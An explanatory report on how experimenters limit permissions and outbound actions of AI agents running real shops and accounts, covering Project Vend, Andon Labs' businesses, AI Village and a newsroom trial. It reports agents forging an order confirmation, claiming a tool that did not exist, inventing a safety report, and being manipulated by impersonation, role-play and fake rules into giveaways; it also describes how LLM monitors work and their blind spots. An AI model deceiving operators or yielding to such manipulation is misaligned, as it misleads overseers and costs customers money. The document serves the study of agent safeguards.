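# Limiting permissions and outbound actions in live AI agent experiments

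## What live agent experiments are and where limits can be placed

A live agent experiment is a study in which an AI agent acts on real accounts, money, systems or people. Since 2025 researchers have put agents in charge of office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and have given other agents their own email accounts and computers. Such agents can order goods, write to strangers, advertise jobs or apply for a permit. Their mistakes can lose other people money or waste their time, so experimenters limit what they can do. The limits range from a sentence in the agent's instructions to a person who approves every purchase, and some are much stronger than others.

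### Agents and tool calls

The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Willison also recorded a vaguer definition that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used, a "system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The short definition is more useful here because an experimenter can alter the tools and the loop.

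A tool is an operation that the agent's operator offers to the model, such as searching the web, sending a message or changing a price. A tool call is the model's request to use one. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the steps. The operator sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool accepts. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its input values. The operator's program reads the request, carries out the operation and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else ends the loop. The model never runs anything itself, so if the operator's program ignores a request to send an email, no email is sent.

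A few tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers instead of in the operator's program, and several searches may take place before the program receives a response. The operator can choose not to enable these tools but has less control over each use of them.

Tools also vary in breadth. A tool that changes a price does only that, while one that runs typed commands or moves the mouse in a web browser can do almost anything a person at the same computer could. In AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, agents send email through the ordinary Gmail page by typing an address, a subject and a body, and then clicking Send. A program can easily check the recipient when the request is "send this text to this address", but this is harder when the program receives only a series of clicks and keystrokes.

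### Why researchers give agents real access

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs on a real shop in Anthropic's office to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase of that work, explains that simulations have limits and that the real shop exposed Anthropic to various situations nobody expected.

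Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a safety reason for real deployments, which is that they can reveal problems before those problems do widespread harm. By then, the company had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than 500 human users. Users tried to fool the agents, usually several times a day at every site. This gave Andon Labs a lot of free testing, but the company conceded that such customers made the setting less realistic.

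Shapira, Wendler and colleagues argued in *Agents of Chaos* that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use. They invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents. They took their reasoning from security testing, where one concrete counterexample proves that a weakness exists. This method cannot show how often a failure occurs, and they did not try to estimate that.

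Sage's case for letting agents contact the outside world rests on the tasks it wanted to study. Adam Binksmith, co-creator of its AI Village, wanted to learn how well agents could run a merchandise store or organise an in-person event, which can't be observed without such contact. Not everyone accepts that these projects are mainly research. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) described the San Francisco shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

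### From the model's decision to the effect

An outbound action is anything an agent does that takes effect outside the experiment, such as an email, a purchase, a public post or a permit application. Limits can be placed at five points between the model's decision and that effect: the instructions, the tool, the account, the network and a person.

A customer's request can lead an agent to contact an outside organisation, as happened with Andon Labs' vending machines. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, emailed a partnership programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and proposed a licensing deal unrelated to its snack business.

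The operator could have limited this email in the instructions by telling the agent to write only to suppliers of food and drink. Once the model had called the tool with a recipient, a subject and a body, the program behind the tool could have checked the address against an allowlist of permitted recipients and refused any other. A tool can also accept the call and send nothing. Anthropic did this in the first phase of its office shop, where the email tool could not send real email and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

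If the program passes a message on, it has to use an email account, which an administrator can set to deliver only within one organisation. The message then has to cross a network, where a firewall can block connections to mail servers or webmail sites. A person can also hold the message for review. In this case, a reviewer caught the email before it reached MIT. None of the five limits could have recalled the email after it arrived.

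Some customers of an Andon Labs machine created a profile on the workplace chat service Slack that matched an Andon Labs employee's. The software showed the agent only a display name, so the agent had no good way to tell the two apart, and the impostors persuaded it to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each.

Instructions could have set a minimum price or a maximum order size. The prompt for Anthropic's office shop, part of which Willison reproduced, warned the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and told it not to order far more than about 30 of each product. At the tool level, a program can reject orders above a set amount, or the operator can leave out the payment tool. At the account level, a card issuer can decline charges above the card's limit. A network rule can block shopping sites. Andon Labs left the last step to a person, and nobody placed the order.

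The agent had still agreed to the sale. The customers were playing a trick, but a real buyer might have relied on the offer, and a check on orders does not prevent offers. A leak is either an effect that a limit was meant to prevent but did not, or a harm that occurred by a route the limit did not cover. An unauthorised MacBook order would have been a leak of the first kind. A costly promise to a real buyer would have been a leak of the second kind, even if the purchase check worked perfectly.

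### Instructed and enforced limits

An instructed limit exists only as text that the agent is told to follow. An enforced limit is one that software, a bank, a network or a person applies regardless of what the agent decides.

An experimenter who does not want an agent to email strangers can write "do not email strangers" in its instructions. This limit can fail in the model's own reasoning. The model may treat a supplier it found five minutes ago as a business contact, or a customer may persuade it to make an exception. Andon Labs found that its agents commonly gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. The operator may learn that the agent emailed a stranger only when the recipient complains.

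The other option is to give the agent an email account that cannot send messages to strangers. A customer cannot remove this limit by persuading the agent. The limit fails if the agent finds another way to reach strangers, such as a contact form on a website or a second email account. It can also block messages the experimenter would have welcomed, such as one to a new supplier.

Sage faced this choice in December 2025, after AI Village agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers. It added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompts. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, at first thought this a poor substitute for disabling the agents' email accounts, but then realized that the agents had open access to a computer and could use a browser to register for free webmail. Disabling the accounts would not have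 prevented this, whereas the instruction applied to every route, including ones nobody had thought of. To enforce the rule fully, Sage would have had to restrict the browser or the network too.

The reliability of an instructed limit also depends on where the operator keeps the instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents' operating instructions were in ordinary files that the agents could edit, so an agent could change or remove any limit written there.

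A requirement for human approval can be either instructed or enforced. "Ask someone before buying anything" is an instructed limit if the agent also holds a working payment card. Anthropic enforced the same rule in the second phase of its shop by giving the agent a browser but no way to pay. "Ask someone when in doubt" is weaker still, because it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could send email and run commands on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

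An agent's description of its own limits is poor evidence of what they are. One Andon Labs agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, told a member of staff that it filled an Amazon shopping cart with a script that always stopped for a human to click the final button. No such script existed, although the agent gave its name and listed its inputs. Experimenters have to read the tool list, the account settings and the network rules themselves.

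### Three questions to ask of an outbound action

How tight a limit should be depends on the action. Can anyone undo it? Does it reach bystanders? And whom does it bind?

A shopkeeper can reverse a price change in seconds. Cancelling an order takes another message and some of the supplier's time, and an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. A check at the end of the day may therefore be enough for price changes, but emails need to be checked before they are sent. Andon Labs made a similar distinction after the MacBook episode, when it decided to keep a person involved in high-stakes tool calls until it could trust its models and controls to withstand such tricks.

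A bystander is a person affected by the experiment who never agreed to take part. The twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos* volunteered, so they were not bystanders. The MIT staff would have been bystanders if they had received the licensing proposal, and most suppliers and public officials who deal with an agent are bystanders too. Willison (2026) objected to the Stockholm café because suppliers and a police permit office had spent time on an agent's errors without agreeing to take part. He argued that experimenters should keep a human operator in the loop for "outbound actions that affect other people". Binksmith was less concerned about the AI Village emails because he expected the wasted time to be minimal, though he accepted that Sage should probably have changed the prompt sooner. They disagree about whether wasting a little of someone's time is acceptable when that person had no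 say.

The last question is easy to overlook because an agent can create obligations for its operator without spending anything. The Stockholm agent set up contracts for electricity and internet, according to *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026). In San Francisco, the agent hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs is formally their employer and guarantees their pay. A spending cap may stop a payment, but the operator still owes the money. Liability can also arise without a contract. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a café customer got food poisoning.

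### The five sets of experiments

Five sets of experiments have enough public documentation to compare. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the office shop. The Wall Street Journal then tried a version in its newsroom, and To Vima carried the reporter's article. Andon Labs later opened two businesses of its own, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. They count as one set but have separate rows in the table because their models and budgets differed. SFist (2026) described the San Francisco shop's spending instructions. The list of the shop's communication tools comes from Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, which should be treated with some caution because it is written in the agent's own voice. AI Village and *Agents of Chaos* gave their agents general-purpose computers instead of a business to run.

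| Experiment and operator | Dates | Models | Money | Messages | Computers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend: Anthropic and Andon Labs | 2025, two phases | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | Agent set prices; people made purchases | Slack; simulated email in phase one | Web search, later a browser | Anthropic |
| Wall Street Journal trial: Anthropic, in the newsroom | Late 2025, three weeks | Customised Claude | Agent ordered stock and set prices | Project Vend setups | Project Vend setups | To Vima, Anthropic |
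| San Francisco shop: Andon Labs | From April 2026; still running in August | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Company credit card; told to spend under $100,000 | Email, Slack, phone | Shop website, social media | SFist, Barmann, Andon Market |
| Stockholm café: Andon Labs | From mid-April 2026 | Google's Gemini | Budget of just over $21,000 | Slack, supplier email, job sites | Online permit services | Brooks, Willison |
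| AI Village: Sage | From April 2025 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Charity fundraising, merchandise store | Group chat; a Google Workspace account each | Open computer access with a browser | Willison |
| *Agents of Chaos*: Northeastern University and others | February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (four agents), Claude Opus 4.6 (two) | Not part of the setup | Discord chat, ProtonMail email | An isolated virtual machine each, with unrestricted commands | Shapira and colleagues |

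## Project Vend: an office shop where people made the purchases

Project Vend started in spring 2025 in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but in both phases Anthropic wrote up, it could not complete a purchase without a person. This restriction stopped some expensive mistakes, but it did not keep Claudius from giving away goods or making reckless promises, because neither required a purchase.

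### Phase one: an email tool that sent nothing

Anthropic ran the first phase for about a month, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund said they built a first version in about three days. They reused almost all the code from their simulated vending business and replaced the parts that simulated the world.

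Claudius could search the real web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to Anthropic employees on Slack. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It also had an email tool for writing to wholesalers and for asking Andon Labs to restock or inspect the machine. Andon Labs charged the shop by the hour for this physical work. The tool didn't send real emails, and nobody told Claudius that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler.

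Two other accounts describe the email differently. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article from February 2026, wrote that messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs' staff first. Willison wrote that someone intercepted and reviewed the emails before they reached the outside world. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a review lets useful messages out but may occasionally miss a bad one, whereas a closed tool lets nothing out even if the staff are careless. On either description, Claudius could not contact a stranger by itself.

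That was useful on 31 March 2025, when Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also insisted that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when they objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. An agent in that state with a working email account could have started negotiating with rival companies or alarmed people who didn't know they were dealing with an AI agent.

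The closed tool may have had a drawback. Anthropic conceded that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them, including that it was using Slack where it had expected email. Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode, and the deception may have had nothing to do with it. But when an agent behaves strangely, an experimenter who has simulated part of its world has one more possible cause to consider.

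### A balance that the agent could not overdraw

The agent's instructions said that a balance below $0 meant bankruptcy. Backlund explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast episode from August 2025, that the agent's "bank account" was an entry in Andon Labs' own database, not a real account. When customers paid, the money appeared in the agent's balance.

In one of the real shops, an agent with roughly $1,600 tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The software returned an error because the order exceeded the balance. The agent then bought three of them, so it still spent nearly all its money on one product and had about $100 left. Backlund said that the models seemed to have no notion of saving money for later. A cap on the balance protects the operator from debt, but it doesn't make the agent spend more sensibly within the cap.

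A person made the actual purchases. The November 2025 CBS News article *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* described people reviewing Claudius's purchase requests and stepping in when it got stuck. According to Backlund, Andon Labs was always involved when an agent requested a big purchase, but was "very lenient". He said the staff would refuse, for example, a titanium cube for about $6,000 ordered by an agent that a customer had badly tricked.

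This leniency explains how the shop could lose so much money on metal cubes. An employee asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted them prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reported that the value fell 17% in a single day in April.

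Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, so its staff could have refused the cubes. They had good reason not to, because Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could run a shop and would have learned little if a person had vetoed every bad business decision. But "a person approves purchases" is then an incomplete description of the limit. The reviewers were looking for tricks and large sums, so an honest but unprofitable order could pass.

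### Phase two: a browser without a way to pay

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gained a web browser and could compare prices and delivery times across suppliers' sites. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would have to check with a human before buying. The same rule applied when the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the company's offices in New York and London.

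Several of the new tools addressed losses from phase one. The inventory system now always displayed what the shop had paid for each item. Claudius could also create payment links to collect a customer's money before anyone ordered the goods. Payment links protect the shop from customers who never pay, but not from prices that are too low.

Anthropic changed Claudius's instructions rather than adding new classifiers (programs that screen messages for attempts at manipulation) or other sophisticated guardrails. When somebody asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the cost and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic, and Anthropic counted this among its most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

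An instructed limit can help a good deal when the customer is honest. Claudius quoted bad prices mostly because it was guessing, and a procedure corrects that. Such a limit helps much less when a customer gives the agent false facts to reason from.

### The supervising agent's record

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel. In one message, the manager said that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could have a margin below 50%. These rules were text passed from one model to another, so they were still limits set by instruction.

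The supervisor seemed to do well on the measures that had prompted its appointment. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. The supervisor denied more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of a customer, but it granted about eight times as many.

Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic noted that a discount gives up some or all of the profit on a sale, whereas a refund or store credit gives up all the revenue. The shop could now lose money through refunds and credits instead of discounts. An experimenter who tracked only discounts would have judged the supervisor a success. Anthropic concluded that the shop might have become profitable despite the supervisor.

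Even the fall in discounts is hard to credit to the supervisor alone, because Anthropic was also improving Claudius's prompts and tools, and its employees were tiring of pestering the agent for deals. Nobody tested the same setup without the supervisor.

Backlund described in Latent Space how the two agents came to agree. The supervisor would first defend the margin, Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and the supervisor would allow an exception. After more such exchanges, the two held the same view. Petersson's hypothesis was that both were helpful assistants underneath, and that as they talked for hours, their context (the text each model was working from) filled up with each other's messages and the instruction to be ruthless had less influence. Some mornings the staff found that the agents had chatted all night about "eternal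 transcendence". Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

Customers could also interfere directly with the supervisor's authority. Claudius organised a vote on a name for the new manager, and one participant told it that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had pledged the votes of all Apple employees. Claudius added 164,000 votes to the tally. It later came to believe that the vote was about who should hold the job, and announced that an Anthropic employee had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to take back control and install the agent they had already chosen, which they could do because they held the real authority. If Claudius had been able to change who approved its requests, a customer could have changed the approver just by persuading Claudius in Slack.

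### Monitoring seven machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs was running seven machines on six different models, with total sales of over $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the network was small enough for staff to follow almost every customer interaction on Slack, but they could not read all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and long conversations with one another.

For that, Andon Labs used other language models as monitors, which ran alongside the shop agents and reported clear misbehaviour in real time. To save money, Andon Labs gave each monitor only a short window of messages to read. The windows overlapped so that a revealing exchange would not be cut in half. For example, if one window covered messages 1 to 20 and the next covered 15 to 34, a conversation from message 17 to 23 would appear whole in the second window.

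Andon Labs acknowledged that a monitor reading only a short window can miss problems. For example, the window may include the agent's message "your order is on its way" but not enough history to show that the agent never contacted a supplier. Andon Labs therefore also exported the agents' histories from time to time, divided them into much longer overlapping chunks, and had a reasoning model search those for problems, which catches more of them but later.

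The company also tried to draw out the agents' intentions. Each agent received a scheduled daily message asking it to reflect on its goals. Each was also told that it could write private notes nobody else could see, but staff and monitor models read them. Andon Labs told its reasoning models to summarise their reasoning too, but accepted that a more capable model might realise someone was reading the summary and leave out its real motives.

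This kind of monitoring doesn't prevent problems, because the customer has already read a bad promise by the time a monitor reports it. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had started to experiment with a stronger check, in which a trusted model edited an agent's reply before the customer saw it or the system blocked the reply entirely. The idea resembled work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studies how to use models safely even if they cannot be trusted. In August 2025 the shops did not yet ordinarily run this way. Backlund said in 2026 that reviewing the logs through a mixture of skimming and occasional checks by models was probably missing some things.

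### What the human reviewers caught

The two clearest errors that people caught were the licensing proposal to MIT and the MacBooks at $5 each. In the MIT email, the agent described its snack business as a services company with a client and said it was prepared to move quickly. The draft contained nothing dangerous, so a filter for harmful content would probably have passed it, but a person could immediately see that a vending machine business had no reason to license language-processing algorithms from a university.

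When asked where he would put a human reviewer if he could have only one or two checks, Backlund chose email first. In the vending set-up, orders to suppliers also went by email, so one reviewer could stop both embarrassing messages and unwise purchases.

The MacBook case tested the purchase check more severely. The agent had been deceived about who was speaking to it, so its own judgement offered little protection. Andon Labs accepted that better foresight would have prevented the impersonation, but argued that nobody can find every such hole before deployment. This is the best reason for having a person at the last step. The person approving the order could see that buying a laptop and reselling it for $5 is absurd without knowing about Slack display names, but only if the request showed the resale price. A request that listed only a MacBook and its ordinary cost might have looked like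 any other special order.

Andon Labs, the company that ran the machines, chose these two incidents. It did not publish how many messages and purchases its staff reviewed or how many they refused, so the reviewers' error rate is unknown. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a person at the last step stopped actions that the agent's instructions and judgement had failed to stop.

When a step depends on a person, someone also has to be available to do it. Andon Labs processed refunds by hand, and its team once did not respond for a while as customers asked for their money. After about half an hour without a reply, the shop's supervising agent was writing, largely in capitals, about a "nuclear payment" crisis and the destruction of its empire, and it filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases this kind of escalation stopped agents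 from using their tools efficiently. The manual refund check protected the money, but the delay kept customers waiting and left the agent less able to help them.

### Prices and payments

Claudius could change a price or promise a discount without approval. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and then into applying those codes to other people's earlier quotes. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus reported that one employee made up a code and received 100% off. CBS News reported that another got $200 from Claudius by saying that it had already committed to a discount.

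An employee asked why the shop had a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers. Claudius praised the question and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In phase one, Claudius did refuse requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent usually withstood tricks of one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story that a customer built up over ten or more. A test that records a refusal of a single sly request would therefore overstate how well a limit set by instructions holds.

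Claudius also made a payment error that no customer was trying to cause. It took payments through the payment app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The purchase check could not prevent this because the money was going from the customer to the shop. If the made-up name had belonged to a real Venmo user, customers would have been paying a stranger. The payment links of phase two were a better method because the agent could send a link produced by a tool instead of typing an account name from memory.

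### Store credit, onions and a security guard

The largest reported loss on paper came from a promotion called Happy Hour, run by a Claude Sonnet 4 agent in one of Andon Labs' machines. The agent was selling everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. In the conversations, which Andon Labs published under invented names, a customer called Mark saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked for credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

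Ben then asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. After Ben told it to do the sum correctly, it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After another $13 of Happy Hour orders, he had $48,987 left, and the shop had received nothing for the credit.

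Purchase limits did not apply to any of this, because the agent bought nothing and its cash balance did not fall. The database that had blocked a $2,500 purchase recorded the money the agent had, whereas store credit is money the shop owes. To catch the sale, the software would have had to cap outstanding credit or require approval before the agent issued any.

The promotion ended after someone asked the agent whether it was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message, estimating the cost of the goods it had promised at $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It then cancelled the Happy Hour orders. It could do this because the customers were playing a game with a vending machine. A member of the public who had paid for goods might have insisted on getting them.

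In Anthropic's offices, an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. The supervising agent responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. The shop would pay him the difference if the market price was higher, and he would pay the shop if it was lower. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

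Under those terms the shop would not have bought any onions. A person checking purchases would have had nothing to review before January, and then perhaps only a small payment to settle the difference. The legal problem was the agreement itself, which the agents could make by sending a Slack message.

An employee reported seeing people take items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another member of staff pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius backed down and said the arrangement would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. The chief executive was also an agent, and it approved most of Claudius's requests. As in the previous case, the check was a colleague who happened to be reading the conversation.

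### False statements and false confirmations

Some of the agents' statements concerned the safeguards themselves. When Backlund, an Andon Labs employee, challenged the GPT-5 agent that claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, it said the tool wasn't visible on the tool list because it ran on a separate server. Backlund told the agent that lying could lead to a new underlying model, closer monitoring or a permanent shutdown. The agent promised to stop preparing carts but didn't admit that it had never prepared one. It also asked for a cardholder to click the button for a $299 Apple Watch.

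Because the imaginary tool always stopped for a human, an operator who believed that claim might have decided that purchases were already under control. In this case they were, but only because the agent had no means of paying.

Another agent produced false evidence of a purchase. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent had falsely told a customer an order was placed. When Andon Labs asked for the confirmation, the agent sent itself an email made to look like one and forwarded it as proof. A reviewer who relies on documents that pass through the agent is therefore relying on the agent. The supplier's own records would have shown whether the order was placed.

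Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for the latest monthly safety inspection report on its machine. No such report existed, but the agent supplied a made-up link and a summary stating that the wiring and fire suppression complied with the rules. It also claimed to have emailed him a copy. The agent hadn't bought or sent anything, so the purchase and email checks had nothing to act on. In an ordinary workplace, someone might have filed the summary and skipped the inspection.

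Andon Labs thought that practically all the deception it found was of this type, with an agent making something up to please the person it was dealing with. It saw no agent collecting sensitive information or refusing to be shut down. That makes the motive less worrying, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a customer who relies on a false safety record.

### Colleagues trying to fool the agent

Most of the customers worked at Anthropic or other AI companies, and many were trying to make the agents misbehave. The number of incidents at these machines is therefore a poor guide to how often similar incidents would happen elsewhere.

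Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told The Cognitive Revolution that the shops in AI laboratories were probably less realistic than the simulation. His co-founder Backlund was not sure, because he thought people would try to mess with any agent that had a chat window. Petersson accepted that, but said the simulation would be a better guide than the laboratory shops if a company installed a machine without mentioning that an AI ran it.

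The same customers also limited the damage. They pointed out the law on onions and the minimum wage, and they put up with cancelled orders. A hostile stranger would have done neither. So the Project Vend shops probably faced more attacks than a normal shop, but less harm from each successful one. Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in the game, which was one reason Anthropic gave Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters for more testing.

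Later models did better against crude tricks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described a trial where about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter of official approval for a request, written on hotel notepaper. A year after the first installation, Petersson said he doubted humans could run the vending business much better.

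Vendo still lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together. It recorded items as obtained when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Nobody had deceived it, and a person approving its purchases could not have caught an order that it had marked complete but never submitted.

### When the agents could buy for themselves

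By June 2026 the agents in Project Vend could buy from Amazon by operating a computer. Backlund gave Latent Space an example from a few weeks earlier. While the two agents were discussing who should buy an item, Seymour Cash, the supervisor, told Claudius to step away because it would handle the purchase. Claudius had already begun the checkout and did not read the message until it had finished. Its cheerful note that the order was placed appeared directly below the supervisor's message.

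In August 2025 Andon Labs had reported months of operation without an agent trying to overrule or sidestep a supervisor's decision. Claudius was not trying to do so here either. The instruction and the purchase were handled separately, and the purchase went through before the instruction arrived. This could not have happened under the earlier arrangement, because the checkout had to wait for a person.

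## The Wall Street Journal trial: an $80 limit and an AI supervisor

In November 2025 Anthropic offered Claudius to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, whose staff were the first outsiders to try it. Joanna Stern, a reporter there, looked after the vending machine and described the three-week trial in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). At first a person had to approve every order. Later Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without a person's approval, and a second agent supervised it. Reporters talked Claudius into giving everything away under both arrangements.

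### A newsroom Anthropic did not control

Anthropic wanted new testers for Claudius and a hostile setting it did not control. The customers in Anthropic's offices were colleagues, and some had stepped in when the agents were about to break the law. Journalists had no such loyalty to the project and were going to publish whatever went wrong.

The customers were still unusual, because they knew they were dealing with an AI agent and many wanted to see it fail. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, called them the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen". Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

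Andon Labs built the machine and its software. The machine was a cabinet with a large refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius could track only the items that people logged or paid for. Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and recorded the stock. Claudius researched products that the journalists requested on Slack, decided what to buy and set the prices, which went straight to the touch screen. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000.

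### How the prices fell to zero

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the first phase at Anthropic's office. While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", turned down cigarettes because of age restrictions and licensing, and objected to selling underwear.

Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on a Monday when everything would be free.

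That giveaway had an end time. Rob Barry, the newsroom's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero.

Operators normally want an agent to follow the rules of the organisation hosting it, and Barry's trick exploited this. Claudius accepted his account of those rules without checking it. It also failed to notice that free snacks would not fix a problem with someone's identity.

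Stern had to approve purchases in this version, but Claudius could change prices without approval. A minimum price in the touch screen's software would have stopped both giveaways, no matter how convincing a story Claudius was told. This limit would have had little downside, since a person could still have approved an occasional free sample.

Claudius also told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash beside the machine for her, and Stern found her looking for it one morning. Neither a purchase check nor a minimum price would have prevented this message.

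### Who approved the PlayStation

Around the time the prices fell to zero, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and several bottles of wine. Someone had persuaded it that the PlayStation was for "marketing purposes". Everything arrived, and Claudius gave it all away, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation and kept the fish.

Stern wrote that Claudius approved these purchases, but also that in the first version a human, Stern herself, had to approve each one. Her sequence of events puts the PlayStation purchase in the first version, so she probably approved it, but she did not say whether she did or who placed the order with the retailer.

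The PlayStation purchase is therefore poor evidence about the $80 limit, which came later and which a console would have exceeded several times over. It is better evidence about human approval. The approver was a journalist writing about what the agent would do, and refusing its strangest purchases would have spoiled the experiment. Andon Labs' staff had been lenient for a similar reason when Claudius bought tungsten cubes. Anyone who relies on human approval to limit spending has to consider whether the approver has a reason to let bad purchases through.

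The agent's early refusals did not last either. Claudius later offered to buy cigarettes, underwear, stun guns and pepper spray, though Stern did not report that any of these arrived. It had refused cigarettes partly because selling them requires a licence, but selling wine requires one too, and the wine reached the newsroom. An experimenter who tested the agent only on its first day would have recorded several firm refusals and learned little about how it would behave a week later.

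Stern wrote that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by this point, although her headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. A refund for the PlayStation might explain the difference. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, put the debt at about $1,000 when the trial ended. None of the organisations involved published detailed accounts of the trial, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from unwise purchases and how much from free snacks.

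### What is known about the $80 limit

After about a week, the newsroom switched to a second version of Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could now place individual orders worth up to $80 without asking. Neither Stern nor Anthropic said whether software enforced this limit or the agent's instructions just told it to ask before spending more. An attempt to place a larger order might have shown which was true, but Stern described none in this version.

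Anthropic's description of its own offices also leaves it unclear how the $80 limit was enforced. Claudius had no way to pay there in the second phase, yet in the newsroom it was free to place orders of up to $80. Either the newsroom's version was different, or someone at Andon Labs paid for small orders without reviewing them. If a person or program at Andon Labs made the payments, it could easily have refused anything over $80. If Claudius had a card or a shopping account, the limit may have been only a sentence in its prompt.

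The difference could have mattered a great deal with these customers, because a reporter could have forged a memo raising the limit to $800 if it existed only in the agent's instructions.

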